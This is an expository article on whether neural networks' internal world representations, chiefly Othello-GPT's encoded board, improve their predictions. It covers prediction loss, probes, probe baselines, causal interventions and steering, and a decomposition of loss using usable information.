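# Whether internal world representations improve a neural network's predictions, apart from the algorithms that use them

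## Prediction loss, hidden states and the Othello experiments

Neural networks that learn to predict a sequence often encode facts about whatever produced it. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). It takes in the moves of a game of Othello and predicts the next one. Its training data contained only lists of moves, with no picture of the board or statement of the rules. Yet the researchers could recover from the trained network's activations which squares were empty and which colour of disc lay on each of the others. The move the network rates most likely is also almost always legal.

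The network predicts well and encodes the board, but the encoding may not be why it predicts well. Every fact about the board follows from the list of moves, so the encoding adds no information to what the network already has in its input. It may still help, because later steps of the computation can look up a square instead of working it out again from dozens of moves. But in that case, much of the improvement may come from the computation that builds the encoding and uses it to make a prediction, rather than from the encoding itself.

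### Prediction loss and its floor

Othello-GPT predicts the next token in a sequence, as do the large language models behind chatbots. A token is a word or part of a word in text, and a square such as E3 in Othello. At each point the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −ln p. This is zero when p is 1 and about 0.69 when p is one half, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The average penalty over many predictions is called the cross-entropy loss, or prediction loss, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many small steps that each tend to lower this average.

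Prediction loss usually cannot reach zero, because more than one continuation is possible. In the larger of the two Othello training sets, the moves are random choices among the legal ones. Suppose that ten moves are legal and equally likely. The best any predictor can do is to give each of them a probability of one tenth, and whichever move then comes, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. This is the entropy of the next move, and it sets a floor under the loss. If P is the true distribution of the next token and Q is the network's, the expected loss splits exactly into two parts:

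loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) is the entropy, which no predictor can reduce. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far Q departs from P and is zero only when the two are the same. Only this part of the loss depends on the network.

The excess can be very small even when the network makes mistakes. If a network in the same position puts 1% of its probability on illegal moves and divides the other 99% evenly among the ten legal ones, each legal move gets 0.099. The loss is then −ln 0.099, or about 2.31 nats, which is only about 0.01 more than if the network had put no probability on illegal moves. A predictor that spreads its probability evenly over all 60 playable squares has a loss of ln 60, or about 4.09 nats. The network therefore gets nearly the whole benefit of telling legal moves from illegal ones while still making this 1% error, and a network can handle some positions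 quite badly with little effect on its average loss.

The lowest achievable loss also changes during a game, because the number of legal moves changes. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) points out that a loss of 2.0 nats might be perfect in a position with many legal moves and poor in one where a single move is forced. The paper therefore divides a network's excess loss, meaning its loss above the minimum, by the excess loss of uniform guessing and subtracts the result from 1. A network at the minimum scores 1, and uniform guessing scores 0. The paper's own network for ordinary Othello scores 0.995, which in a position with ten legal moves would correspond to an excess of about 0.009 nats. Such a network has very little excess loss left to explain, so any account of what the encoded board contributes has to address how the network got so close to the minimum.

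### Layers, attention and the residual stream

Othello-GPT is a transformer, like today's language models but far smaller, with eight layers and about 25 million weights. The network first turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the sequence. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on the inner workings of these networks, describes each layer as reading from this stream and adding its results back to it.

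Within a layer this happens twice. Attention comes first. Several attention heads each combine information from the current position and earlier ones, which is how a move played ten turns ago can affect the current prediction. No head can draw on later positions. Then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. If x is the stream at the start of a layer, the two steps are:

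x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

After the last layer, a linear map turns the stream into one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. A representation is the pattern of activations at a chosen point, considered for the information it carries. It is a world representation if the state of the process that generated the data, such as the board position in an Othello game, can be recovered from it with a simple function. The network's algorithm is the sequence of steps that turns its input into its output.

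Computing an Othello board is harder for a transformer than it may appear. An ordinary program would keep the board in memory and update it after every move. A transformer with eight layers cannot run sixty updates in a row, so it has to work out the current board from all the earlier moves within a few layers. It does this for every point in the game at once.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers find representations with probes, which are simple models trained to recover a chosen fact from a network's activations. To test whether a network encodes the contents of square C4, for example, they run the network on many games, record the activations at one layer along with what was on C4, and train a classifier to predict the square's contents from the activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer, so each answer corresponds to a direction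 in activation space. A nonlinear probe adds a small hidden layer and can pick up more complicated patterns.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) explain in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* why the probe has to be simple. If the function that recovers the board is very complex, its success provides little evidence about the network, because a large enough probe could itself compute the board from a bare record of the moves. Researchers usually guard against this by training the same probe on a network with random weights and comparing the results.

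Even an accurate probe establishes only a correlation between the activations and the board, which leaves open whether the network uses that information. An intervention tests this more directly. The researcher changes the activations partway through a run so that the probe decodes a different board, then lets the part of the network after that point, called the readout, finish the computation. If the predicted moves change to suit the altered board, the readout was using the activations that the researcher changed.

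### How researchers found the board

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares, with four discs in the centre at the start. A player must place each new disc on an empty square where it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a move can alter squares some distance away. A player who has no legal move misses a turn. The board determines which moves are legal, but Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) observe in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* that the contents of some squares make no difference to the next move.

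Li and colleagues used Othello to try to settle a dispute over whether language models memorise surface statistics or form an internal representation of the process that generates their data. They trained one version of their network on part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves. On games outside its training data, the synthetic version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also trained a network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

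The legality of the top choice is a lenient test, since it ignores the probability that the network gives to every other move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) applied a stricter test in *From States to Dynamics*. They let Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by drawing each move at random from its predicted probabilities, and 885 of the games were legal throughout. With 58 generated moves per game, that is roughly one illegal move in 500. By the arithmetic above, the probability given to illegal moves adds about 0.002 nats to the network's loss per prediction, not counting any loss from dividing probability unevenly among the legal moves.

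To test whether the network encoded the board, Li and colleagues next trained probes on its activations to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, misclassifying more than 20% of squares at every layer, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. Nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with more than 25% on the untrained network. The team concluded that the network encoded the board nonlinearly.

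The researchers then edited the network's internal representation of the board. In each test they picked one square and adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output matched the changed board. Later layers partly restored the original disc from information elsewhere in the network, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards. They counted the legal moves on the altered board, took that many of the network's top predictions, and counted as errors the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average was 2.68 errors without the edits and 0.12 with them. On a further 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The unreachable boards are the more convincing test, because the network could not have produced the right moves by recalling a position from a training game.

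*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes failed. They were trained to identify each disc's colour, but the network encodes whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc belongs to the player to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next, so the direction in activation space that corresponds to "black" reverses each turn, and a linear probe for colour has no stable direction to find. When the researchers relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. With colour labels, they had never exceeded 75% on the same network. A linear probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong categories, even if the network encodes the information linearly.

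The new labels also made editing much easier. Nanda and colleagues turned one of the opponent's discs into the player's own by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as low as the earlier, more elaborate method had achieved. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

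Linear probes also recovered the board from transformers that Chawla and colleagues trained on variants of Othello with different rules. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls the two original studies perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models develop world models.

### The two-step reading

Most researchers describe Othello-GPT as working in two steps. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) write in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that the network "first updates its world model of the board state" and then predicts legal moves from it. They number the layers from 0 to 7 and conclude that layers 0 to 4 build the board state, while layers 5 and 6 do most of the computation that finds legal moves. In those two layers, individual neurons respond to the patterns that make a move legal.

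Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that a network learns to distinguish two contexts when doing so helps it predict the next token and so lowers its loss. This is a reason to expect a network trained on Othello moves to distinguish boards with different legal moves. The accuracy of the linear probes in Nanda and colleagues rises from about 91% at the earliest point they measured to 99% in the middle of the network, as one would expect if the early layers were computing the board state.

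Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the network's leading predictions matched the full set of legal moves. From about the thirtieth move of a game, however, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. One possible explanation is that most empty squares are legal by then, so a simpler rule is enough. Yet editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. The researchers suggested that the network contains several circuits for the same task, a circuit being the part of a network that carries out one identifiable piece of its algorithm.

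On the two-step reading, the network's middle layers encode the board in a form that a simple function can recover, and its later layers apply the rules of Othello to that board. Probes test the first claim, but only interventions provide evidence about the second. A network could encode the board and still derive its moves some other way. It could also encode the board perfectly, use it, and still predict badly because its later layers applied the wrong rules. Prediction loss depends only on the probabilities the final layer outputs, so a correct board in the middle layers can lower the loss only through what the remaining layers do with it.

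## What it means to represent a state of the world, and what it means to use it

The claim that Othello-GPT encodes the board and the claim that it uses the board need separate definitions and separate tests.

### A simple map from the activations to the world

In their 2025 paper on world models, Li and colleagues first divide the network into two parts. The first, f₁, turns the input into activations at a middle layer, and the second, f₂, called the readout, turns those activations into the output. In a transformer, these activations must include the residual stream at every token position, because later layers can combine information from several positions.

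The input comes from a world by way of an observation function, α. In Othello the world is a game in progress, and α records its moves as a list. A world in full detail is often impossible to describe mathematically, so the definition refers to a simplified version of it, M. For Othello, M is the contents of the 64 squares. The middle layer contains a world model if there are two simple maps, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, that give the same answer:

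φ(world) = g(f₁(α(world)))

A person who looks at the board and writes down what is on each square computes φ. A linear probe that predicts what is on each square from the activations computes g. If the two agree across games, the activations are a world representation.

Both maps must be simple, as probes must be. Otherwise, a researcher could apply any function to the activations, call the result M, and find a world model in every network. For g, "simple" usually means linear, though it can also mean a single neuron or a small network with a hidden layer. For φ, it often means something a person can understand and label. The two sides need only agree approximately. Li and colleagues accept that a probe can be evidence of a world model even if its accuracy is far from perfect, as long as it is well above chance. They note that a network with such a probe result may combine the model with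 rules of thumb, as they think Othello-GPT does.

The definition does not depend on how accurate the predictions are. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts the next state of a tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. With a complete table the program never makes a mistake, yet they see no point in saying that it has a model of the game. Two move sequences that lead to the same position have separate rows, and nothing in the program marks the positions as the same. Treating the row number as the program's internal state would require another long table to map row numbers to boards, and that map would not be simple.

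A lookup table also fails on inputs it doesn't contain. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot give 13 × 12. Yetman takes Othello-GPT's success on games with an opening missing from its training data as evidence that it isn't using a lookup table. A looser table could get some new cases right by matching each new input to the most similar stored one, but Yetman argues that the categories it sorted inputs into would themselves represent the inputs' features.

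Li and colleagues add further conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" if no equally simple map recovers M from the input itself. This condition can be hard to meet because the input may already contain the model. For example, counts of how often words appear near each other contain rough linear models of geography and social relations, so a network that receives such counts may contain those models without having computed them. Similarly, suppose that n numbers describe the state of a system, but an observer records only one quantity at each moment. By a theorem of Floris Takens, 2n + 1 successive records are generally enough to reconstruct the full state, up to a smooth distortion. A network that holds the hidden state in its middle layer may therefore have done little more than keep its input.

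A world model is "emergent" if no simple map recovers M from the output. (The word does not refer here to abilities that appear suddenly during training.) Finding sentiment in the middle layer is unsurprising when the task is to judge a text's sentiment, because the task practically forces it to be there. Othello-GPT's board is emergent because the output is a set of probabilities for the next move, and many different boards allow the same moves.

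The last condition, "causal", concerns the readout. Nothing in the basic definition guarantees that f₂ depends on the world model at all. The activations could consist of two blocks, with the board in one and a readout that looks only at the other. A world model is causally complete if it determines the whole output, so that for some function φ₂:

f₂(activations) = φ₂(g(activations))

Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in a system like ChatGPT. Their weaker condition is that a world model determine some chosen aspect of the output. Their example is a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews, in which researchers found a single neuron that tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when they fixed the neuron at one value and positive text when they fixed it at another. The neuron therefore controlled the tone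 of the review, though it did not determine the next character.

### Facts that are easy to decode

A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about a fact. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes this exact. As Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains, the information that activations h carry about a property Z is:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

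H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains given the activations h. A probe's average loss cannot fall below H(Z | h), so a loss far below H(Z) guarantees that the activations carry a lot of information about the property. But the input always carries at least as much, as the list of moves does for the Othello board. A network can only make this information easier to read, and a high probe score does not show that it has, because the property may already have been easy to read from the input.

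*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes how a probe for grammatical category can mislead. Suppose a probe identifies the category of words from a language model's activations with 85% accuracy. Many words nearly always belong to one category, so the probe may only be recognising the word and inferring its category from that. A probe for the hidden states of an artificial process can have the same problem. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) reports an experiment with 15 small transformers, trained until their prediction loss was within about 0.02 nats of the best possible. Linear probes were then trained to recover the belief state, meaning the probabilities that an ideal observer would give to the hidden states after seeing the data so far. The probes explained 78% to 93% of the variance, depending on the difficulty of the process. But a baseline that saw only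 the last four tokens did as well or better, and the trained networks had no reliable advantage over an untrained one.

An untrained network can encode facts about its input because its random weights mix the input into many new combinations without erasing it. If there are enough of these combinations, some weighted sum of them will often approximate the fact that the researcher wants. The 2025 study *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* applied the same linear probes to a trained molecule-designing network and to an untrained copy, using 32,054 molecules. For every chemical property, the two networks' scores were within 0.036 of each other. For drug-likeness, the property of most interest, training raised the score from 0.581 to 0.586.

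Such a result is evidence against the claim that training produced the representation. The trained network may still use the representation, since training could have left the early layers mostly unchanged and trained the later ones to use their output. In that case, all of the improvement in prediction would come from the later layers.

One way to tell a trained encoding from a random one is to predict the activations from the encoded state, rather than the state from the activations. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compares trained and random networks whose data depend on a hidden point in a square. With wide enough layers, linear probes recover the point equally well from both. But in the trained network the activations form a flat plane, so the point also predicts the activations linearly. In the random network they form a saddle, and a linear map from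 the point explains only about 20% of their variance. The probe's accuracy doesn't reflect the other variation in the random network's activations. Shen and colleagues also predict activations from features, but to compare how much each feature contributes. In one speech model, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this does not mean that the speaker's identity matters more to the activations. To make that comparison, they predict the activations from many features at once, then remove one feature at a time.

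A flexible probe can also compute the fact itself or memorise which inputs go with which labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks as a check. In Harding's description of the general idea, a control task for grammatical categories assigns each word a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a verb. Because the new labels follow no rule, a probe can get them right only by memorising them. Researchers then accept results only from kinds of probe that fail the control task. Later studies often combine several controls. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), for instance, reports probes trained on shuffled labels alongside probes given only short strings of characters from the text instead of the model's activations.

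### Floors, ceilings and the Othello board

These controls show that a probe score needs something to compare it with. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two reference points. The floor is the score that the same kinds of decoder can reach from a simple summary of the input, without the network. The ceiling is the best score possible from the full input. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe's result becomes the share of that headroom it recovers:

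share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that matches the floor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1. A negative share means the simple summary did better than the network's activations.

Both reference points can change. In one of Garg's experiments, new data contained less information about the quantity, which lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but its share of the headroom rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower score doesn't show that the network's representation became worse.

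Garg used the method to reanalyse the Othello probes on 1,000 games of random legal moves. The ceiling is 1, since the moves determine the board. The floor depends on which summary of the moves the decoder receives, and Garg tried three. The first contains only the move number and the position of the square. The second adds whether one of the last four moves was on that square, who made it, and how far the latest move was from the square. The third adds whether anyone has ever played on the square, who did, and how long ago. This gives the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, so a decoder can beat the third floor only by working out which discs have flipped, or at least guessing better.

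| What the decoder knows | Floor (black/white) | Nonlinear probe's share | Linear probe's share | Floor (mine/theirs) | Linear probe's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 72% | 33% | 0.62 | 96% |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 68% | 24% | 0.66 | 96% |
| Also who placed each disc, and when | 0.80 | 45% | −30% | 0.81 | 92% |

Guessing the most common answer gives an accuracy of 0.46, and disc placement alone takes the decoder most of the way from there to a good score, largely because it shows which squares are empty. On occupied squares, the third floor is only about 0.64. The linear probe for black and white discs reaches 0.74 overall, which is worse than the placement summary, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reaches 0.99 and recovers 92% of the headroom above even the strictest floor. By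 this measure, the network encodes the effects of flips relative to the player about to move.

The 45% for the nonlinear probe probably understates what the activations contain. Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and describes the resulting accuracies as lower bounds. The original study's nonlinear probe had an error rate of 1.7%, which would cover about 91% of the gap between Garg's floor of 0.80 and perfect accuracy. The result for the linear black/white probes is more certain, because the original ones also misclassified more than 20% of squares and so did no better than the placement floor. However, a summary that included a rough guess at the flips would raise the floor and lower every probe's share of the gap.

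The method also separates strong from weak claims about language models. Probes on the model Llama 2 recover the coordinates of places around the world with a score of about 0.9, while predictions from the spelling of the places' names alone score 0.61. For places within New York City, spelling alone scores 0.33, and the probes score 0.22 on the smaller version of the model and 0.36 on the larger. Names there often contain a borough or a street number, so the probes' scores are no evidence of an internal map of the city. The evidence is much stronger for probes that detect whether a statement is true. After training on statements that compare numbers, they classify Spanish–English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy, while a decoder given only the wording performs at chance.

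### Deployable and inert representations

Floors and ceilings do not show whether the network uses what a probe finds. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies this as a general problem for probing.

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) provides terms for the difference between representing a state and using it. A representation is deployable in a context if it plays a causal role in the network's response there. It is inert in that context if a probe can decode it but it plays no such role. It is flexibly deployable if it also plays a causal role in contexts other than the one that produced it.

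The same representation can be deployable in one context and inert in another. Suppose a language model reads a description of a town and its activations encode the street plan. This encoded plan may help the model predict the next sentence of the description. If someone then asks for a route to the station and the encoded plan has no influence on the answer, it is inert for that question, even if a probe can decode it accurately. Li and colleagues similarly describe what they call a local world model, which holds only for some states of the world. They suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local world models.

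A representation is deployable if it changes even one probability slightly, whether or not the change is an improvement, so a deployable representation may contribute almost nothing to lowering the loss. Calling a representation inert is a stronger claim, because it requires evidence that the representation has no causal role at all, and an experiment can fail to find one for several reasons.

Researchers can test a probe further before they intervene on the model. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes weak from strong decodability. A fact is weakly decodable if a probe works on new data of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the probe still works, without retraining, after researchers change the parts of the input on which the fact depends. Strong decodability rules out many accidental correlations, but the study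 treats steerability, meaning whether the model uses the signal in its decisions, as a separate question.

### Erasing a fact

The most direct test of use is to remove a fact from the activations and see whether the output gets worse. In amnesic probing, the researcher trains a linear probe for the fact, then removes the directions the probe relies on from the activations. A new probe may still recover the fact from what remains, so the researcher repeats this until linear probes fail. The rest of the network then runs on the edited activations. Removing that many directions might harm the output whatever they encode, so the researcher also removes the same number of random directions for comparison.

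If erasing the fact does much more harm than erasing random directions, the readout probably depended on something in the erased directions, though not necessarily the fact. Harding points out that the same activations carry information about many properties, often along overlapping directions. Suppose a model has to choose between "waves" and "wave" after "The man with the children", and loses its preference when a researcher erases the number of each noun. This could be because the model used number, or because the edit also scrambled its analysis of which noun is the subject. Harding therefore requires an edit to leave probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Researchers can't check every property, so in practice they choose the ones that figure in plausible explanations of the behaviour.

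If erasing a fact has no effect, the network may not use the fact, or the fact may have survived. The procedure removes only what linear probes can find. Harding notes that nonlinear probes can sometimes still recover the property afterwards, and a nonlinear readout within the network might too. The network may also hold a second copy elsewhere, or later layers may make up for the loss. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this kind of self-repair in language models, where later components partly compensate for a disabled attention head, to an extent that varies from one input to another.

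### Swapping a fact between runs

A researcher can also replace a fact with another instead of deleting it. In an interchange intervention, the network processes two inputs, and the researcher copies part of its activations from one run into the other. For instance, if the inputs are two Othello games that differ in what is on C4, the copied activations should make the network predict moves as if C4 were as it is in the game they came from. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that these interventions use only values that the activations take on actual inputs. Erasing a fact may give the activations values that no actual input produces.

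When the output changes to match the other input, the copied activations must contain information that the readout uses to distinguish the two inputs, but it is difficult to identify that information. Harding observes that the method is cleanest when the inputs differ in a single property, such as "he" and "she" in otherwise identical sentences. Such pairs are rare for most facts. In Othello, changing one move usually affects several squares and sometimes the legality of every later move. The test also assumes that the network represented the second input correctly. If it represented the wrong disc on C4 in both games, copying the activations would change nothing, even if the readout relied on them.

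Copying everything at the cut would just reproduce the second run, so an informative swap has to be partial. But a partial swap brings back part of the problem that swaps are supposed to avoid. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) considers activations that normally vary together along several directions. If a researcher copies the value along only one of those directions from another run, each value is normal on its own, but the combination may never occur naturally.

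### Steering towards a different fact

In steering, the researcher changes the activations by adding a direction that should represent a different fact, as Nanda and colleagues did with their "mine" direction. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) applied this method to facts about what belongs to what in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*. For the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted a direction for France, added one for Germany, and counted the steering as successful if the model then gave Germany a higher probability than France.

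The results depended heavily on how the researchers found the directions. On Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded 16% of the time with directions from simple averages and 35% with those from a standard linear classifier. The researchers' own method, which approximates how the model gets from the smaller category to the larger one, succeeded 56% of the time. Random directions of the same length succeeded 0.14% of the time. With only the averages, the researchers might have concluded that these facts had little effect on the model's answers, when the problem was the choice of direction. The measure of success was also lenient, since the new answer only had to overtake the old one. The new answer ranked first among all the options in 31.1% of cases after the edits, up from 1.0% before.

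Accurate decoding did not guarantee successful steering in another model, Qwen3 14B. The probes identified the larger category with 58% to 90% accuracy across five subject areas, while steering worked in 12% to 55% of cases. Directions learned in one subject area often worked for decoding in another but mostly failed for steering. Sakata and colleagues conclude that a probe can rely on information that does not control the model's prediction. Their results do not rule out a better direction for Qwen3 14B as well.

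Steering can also fail because the network represents the fact in more than one place, which is why the original Othello study had to repeat its edits at successive layers. Li and colleagues expect the same in transformers generally. A single failed edit may therefore show only that the fact was still available elsewhere in the network.

A successful edit has a different weakness, which is that it may push the network into a state that no real input produces. The network's response is then weak evidence of how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that many kinds of intervention often move activations outside their natural range. An unnatural value can activate a pathway that is inactive on real inputs but happens to produce the expected answer. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the network normally uses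 the mechanism being tested.

One response is to steer along the curved region that natural activations occupy, instead of in a straight line. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), researchers tried to change the mean of a distribution of numbers that a language model was predicting. Steering along the curve kept the output much closer to the target than steering in a straight line, which tended to distort the distribution. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a similar method that keeps every intermediate step on the surface formed by natural activations.

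The same doubt applies to the edits involving unreachable Othello boards, because the network never enters the corresponding states in normal play. An accidental pathway is still an unlikely explanation, since it would have had to produce almost exactly the right set of legal moves on 1,000 different boards.

That precision matters because an effect on the output shows only that a component makes a difference, which Hu and colleagues call causal relevance. It doesn't show what the component does, which they call its causal role. For example, suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches stops their song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing seems to have disrupted other circuits that could work without that region. To establish a component's role, a researcher has to predict which quantities an edit will change and which it will leave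 unchanged.

Geiger and colleagues give a formal version of this requirement. Suppose that a researcher thinks a network carries out a certain algorithm, and has a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. Then for every permitted edit, two procedures should have the same result:

translate(run the edited network) = run the algorithm with the translated edit

In Othello, a researcher can change the activations that encode square C4 and compare the moves the network then predicts with the legal moves on a real board where C4 has been changed in the same way. If the moves match for all such edits, that is good evidence that the network uses an algorithm that applies the rules to the encoded board. If they match only on some boards, the network may use the encoded board in a way that departs from the rules.

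### Representations that can be wrong

In Harding's philosophical account, activations represent a property for a given task if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the activations could in principle misrepresent the property. A probe tests the first criterion. An edit tests the second by removing the information while leaving other properties alone, and worse performance then indicates that the system was using the information. Harding measures performance by the task's own standard, which may be a loss function, so for a network trained on prediction the test can use prediction loss.

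A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting an apparent mistake in the activations and checking whether the output improves. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. The model may have represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activations to encode a noun should make the model more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. If the edit works as intended but the classification doesn't change, the error must have another cause.

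The test requires knowing how the readout interprets the activations, and a probe is only a proxy for the readout. If a probe wrongly labels a word as a verb, either the network misrepresented the word or the probe misread the activations. Harding proposes using several successful probes of a kind that could plausibly resemble the readout, and requiring that they all agree. She treats the result as a matter of degree, since no experiment can meet the conditions perfectly.

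Yetman accepts versions of the first two criteria but rejects the third, Harding's requirement that correct representation explain success and misrepresentation explain failure. Yetman replies that neither explains anything without the procedure that uses the representation. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost. A driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by keeping to them. Yetman therefore requires that a representation support robust behaviour related to the feature in question, whether or not that behaviour succeeds. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a single task, because a map should help explain journeys between any two points on it.

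The objection is a good reason not to infer an accurate representation from accurate predictions, or a faulty one from errors. It is weaker against Harding's test, which changes only the representation and holds the rest of the network fixed. If Othello-GPT predicts an illegal move and its activations encode the wrong disc on C4, a researcher can correct the encoded disc and rerun the later layers. If the illegal move disappears, the wrong disc caused it. If it remains with the board encoded correctly, the fault is in how the later layers use the board.

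## Dividing prediction loss between the representation and the computation that reads it

Correcting a wrong disc and rerunning the later layers can show where a single mistake came from. Dividing the average loss between the representation and the computation that reads it requires measuring how good a prediction the representation allows, regardless of how the network's own readout uses it.

### Why a representation adds no information

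Let X be the input, such as the moves so far in a game, and let Y be the next token. Let R be the representation at a chosen point in the network, called the cut. The network computes R from X and nothing else. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, no such computation can increase the information about Y:

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; X), or equivalently H(Y | R) ≥ H(Y | X)

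The lowest possible prediction loss given the input X is H(Y | X), the entropy of the next token Y given X. For a predictor that receives the representation R instead of X, the minimum is at least as high. The two minimums are equal if R keeps all the information in X about the next token.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that the sequence of vectors the language model BERT produces from a sentence contains exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. If a probe is meant to measure information, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is therefore "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance. Pimentel and colleagues accepted that BERT might make syntax easier to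 extract, but they knew of almost no attempt to define ease of extraction and did not offer a definition themselves.

In their experiments, they trained probes to predict parts of speech from BERT's vectors and from fastText's, which are the same for a given word in every context. BERT's vectors cannot contain less information than fastText's, because they also identify the word. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the probes did slightly worse with BERT, because with limited training data they could not extract all the information in its vectors.

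### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure of information that accounts for the predictor's computational limits. They give the example of intercepted messages in code. Anyone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so the coded messages contain as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but the plain text is far more useful to anyone with ordinary computing power.

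Their definition starts from a class V of allowed predictors, or readers. V might contain all linear classifiers, for example, or all networks of a certain size. The lowest average loss that any reader in V can reach from R is:

H_V(Y | R) = lowest average of −log f(Y | R), over all readers f in V

The usable information in R is how much access to R lowers the best loss that readers in V can achieve. If V contains every possible function, H_V(Y | R) equals the ordinary conditional entropy H(Y | R). Adding readers to V can lower the best loss but never raise it, so a restricted class never achieves a lower loss than an unrestricted one.

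Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does, even though it can't increase information in the ordinary sense. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a different measure for observers with limited computing power and also concludes that deterministic computation can create information for them. Othello-GPT's early layers may work like decryption, since a reader with only a few layers may be able to do much more with the board than with the moves.

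### Four parts of the loss

Suppose a network has prediction loss L, and let V be a class of readers that includes the network's actual readout. Then:

H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y | R) ≤ H_V(Y | R) ≤ L

The first inequality is the data processing inequality. The second holds because restricting the readers cannot improve the best prediction, and the third because the actual readout is one of the readers in V. Adding up the steps from left to right gives:

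L = H(Y | X) + [H(Y | R) − H(Y | X)] + [H_V(Y | R) − H(Y | R)] + [L − H_V(Y | R)]

| Part of the loss | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | H(Y \| X) | Uncertainty that remains even with the full input |
| Information lost | H(Y \| R) − H(Y \| X) | What the network discarded before the cut |
| Out of reach | H_V(Y \| R) − H(Y \| R) | What R contains but no reader in V can use |
| Shortfall | L − H_V(Y \| R) | How much worse the actual readout does than the best reader in V |

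*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (Santoso, Fadil and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this split for text sequences. As in the derivation above, the readout has to belong to V. If V contains only linear probes but the actual readout consists of several transformer layers, the readout may beat every probe. If it does, the last part of the split is negative and no longer measures a shortfall.

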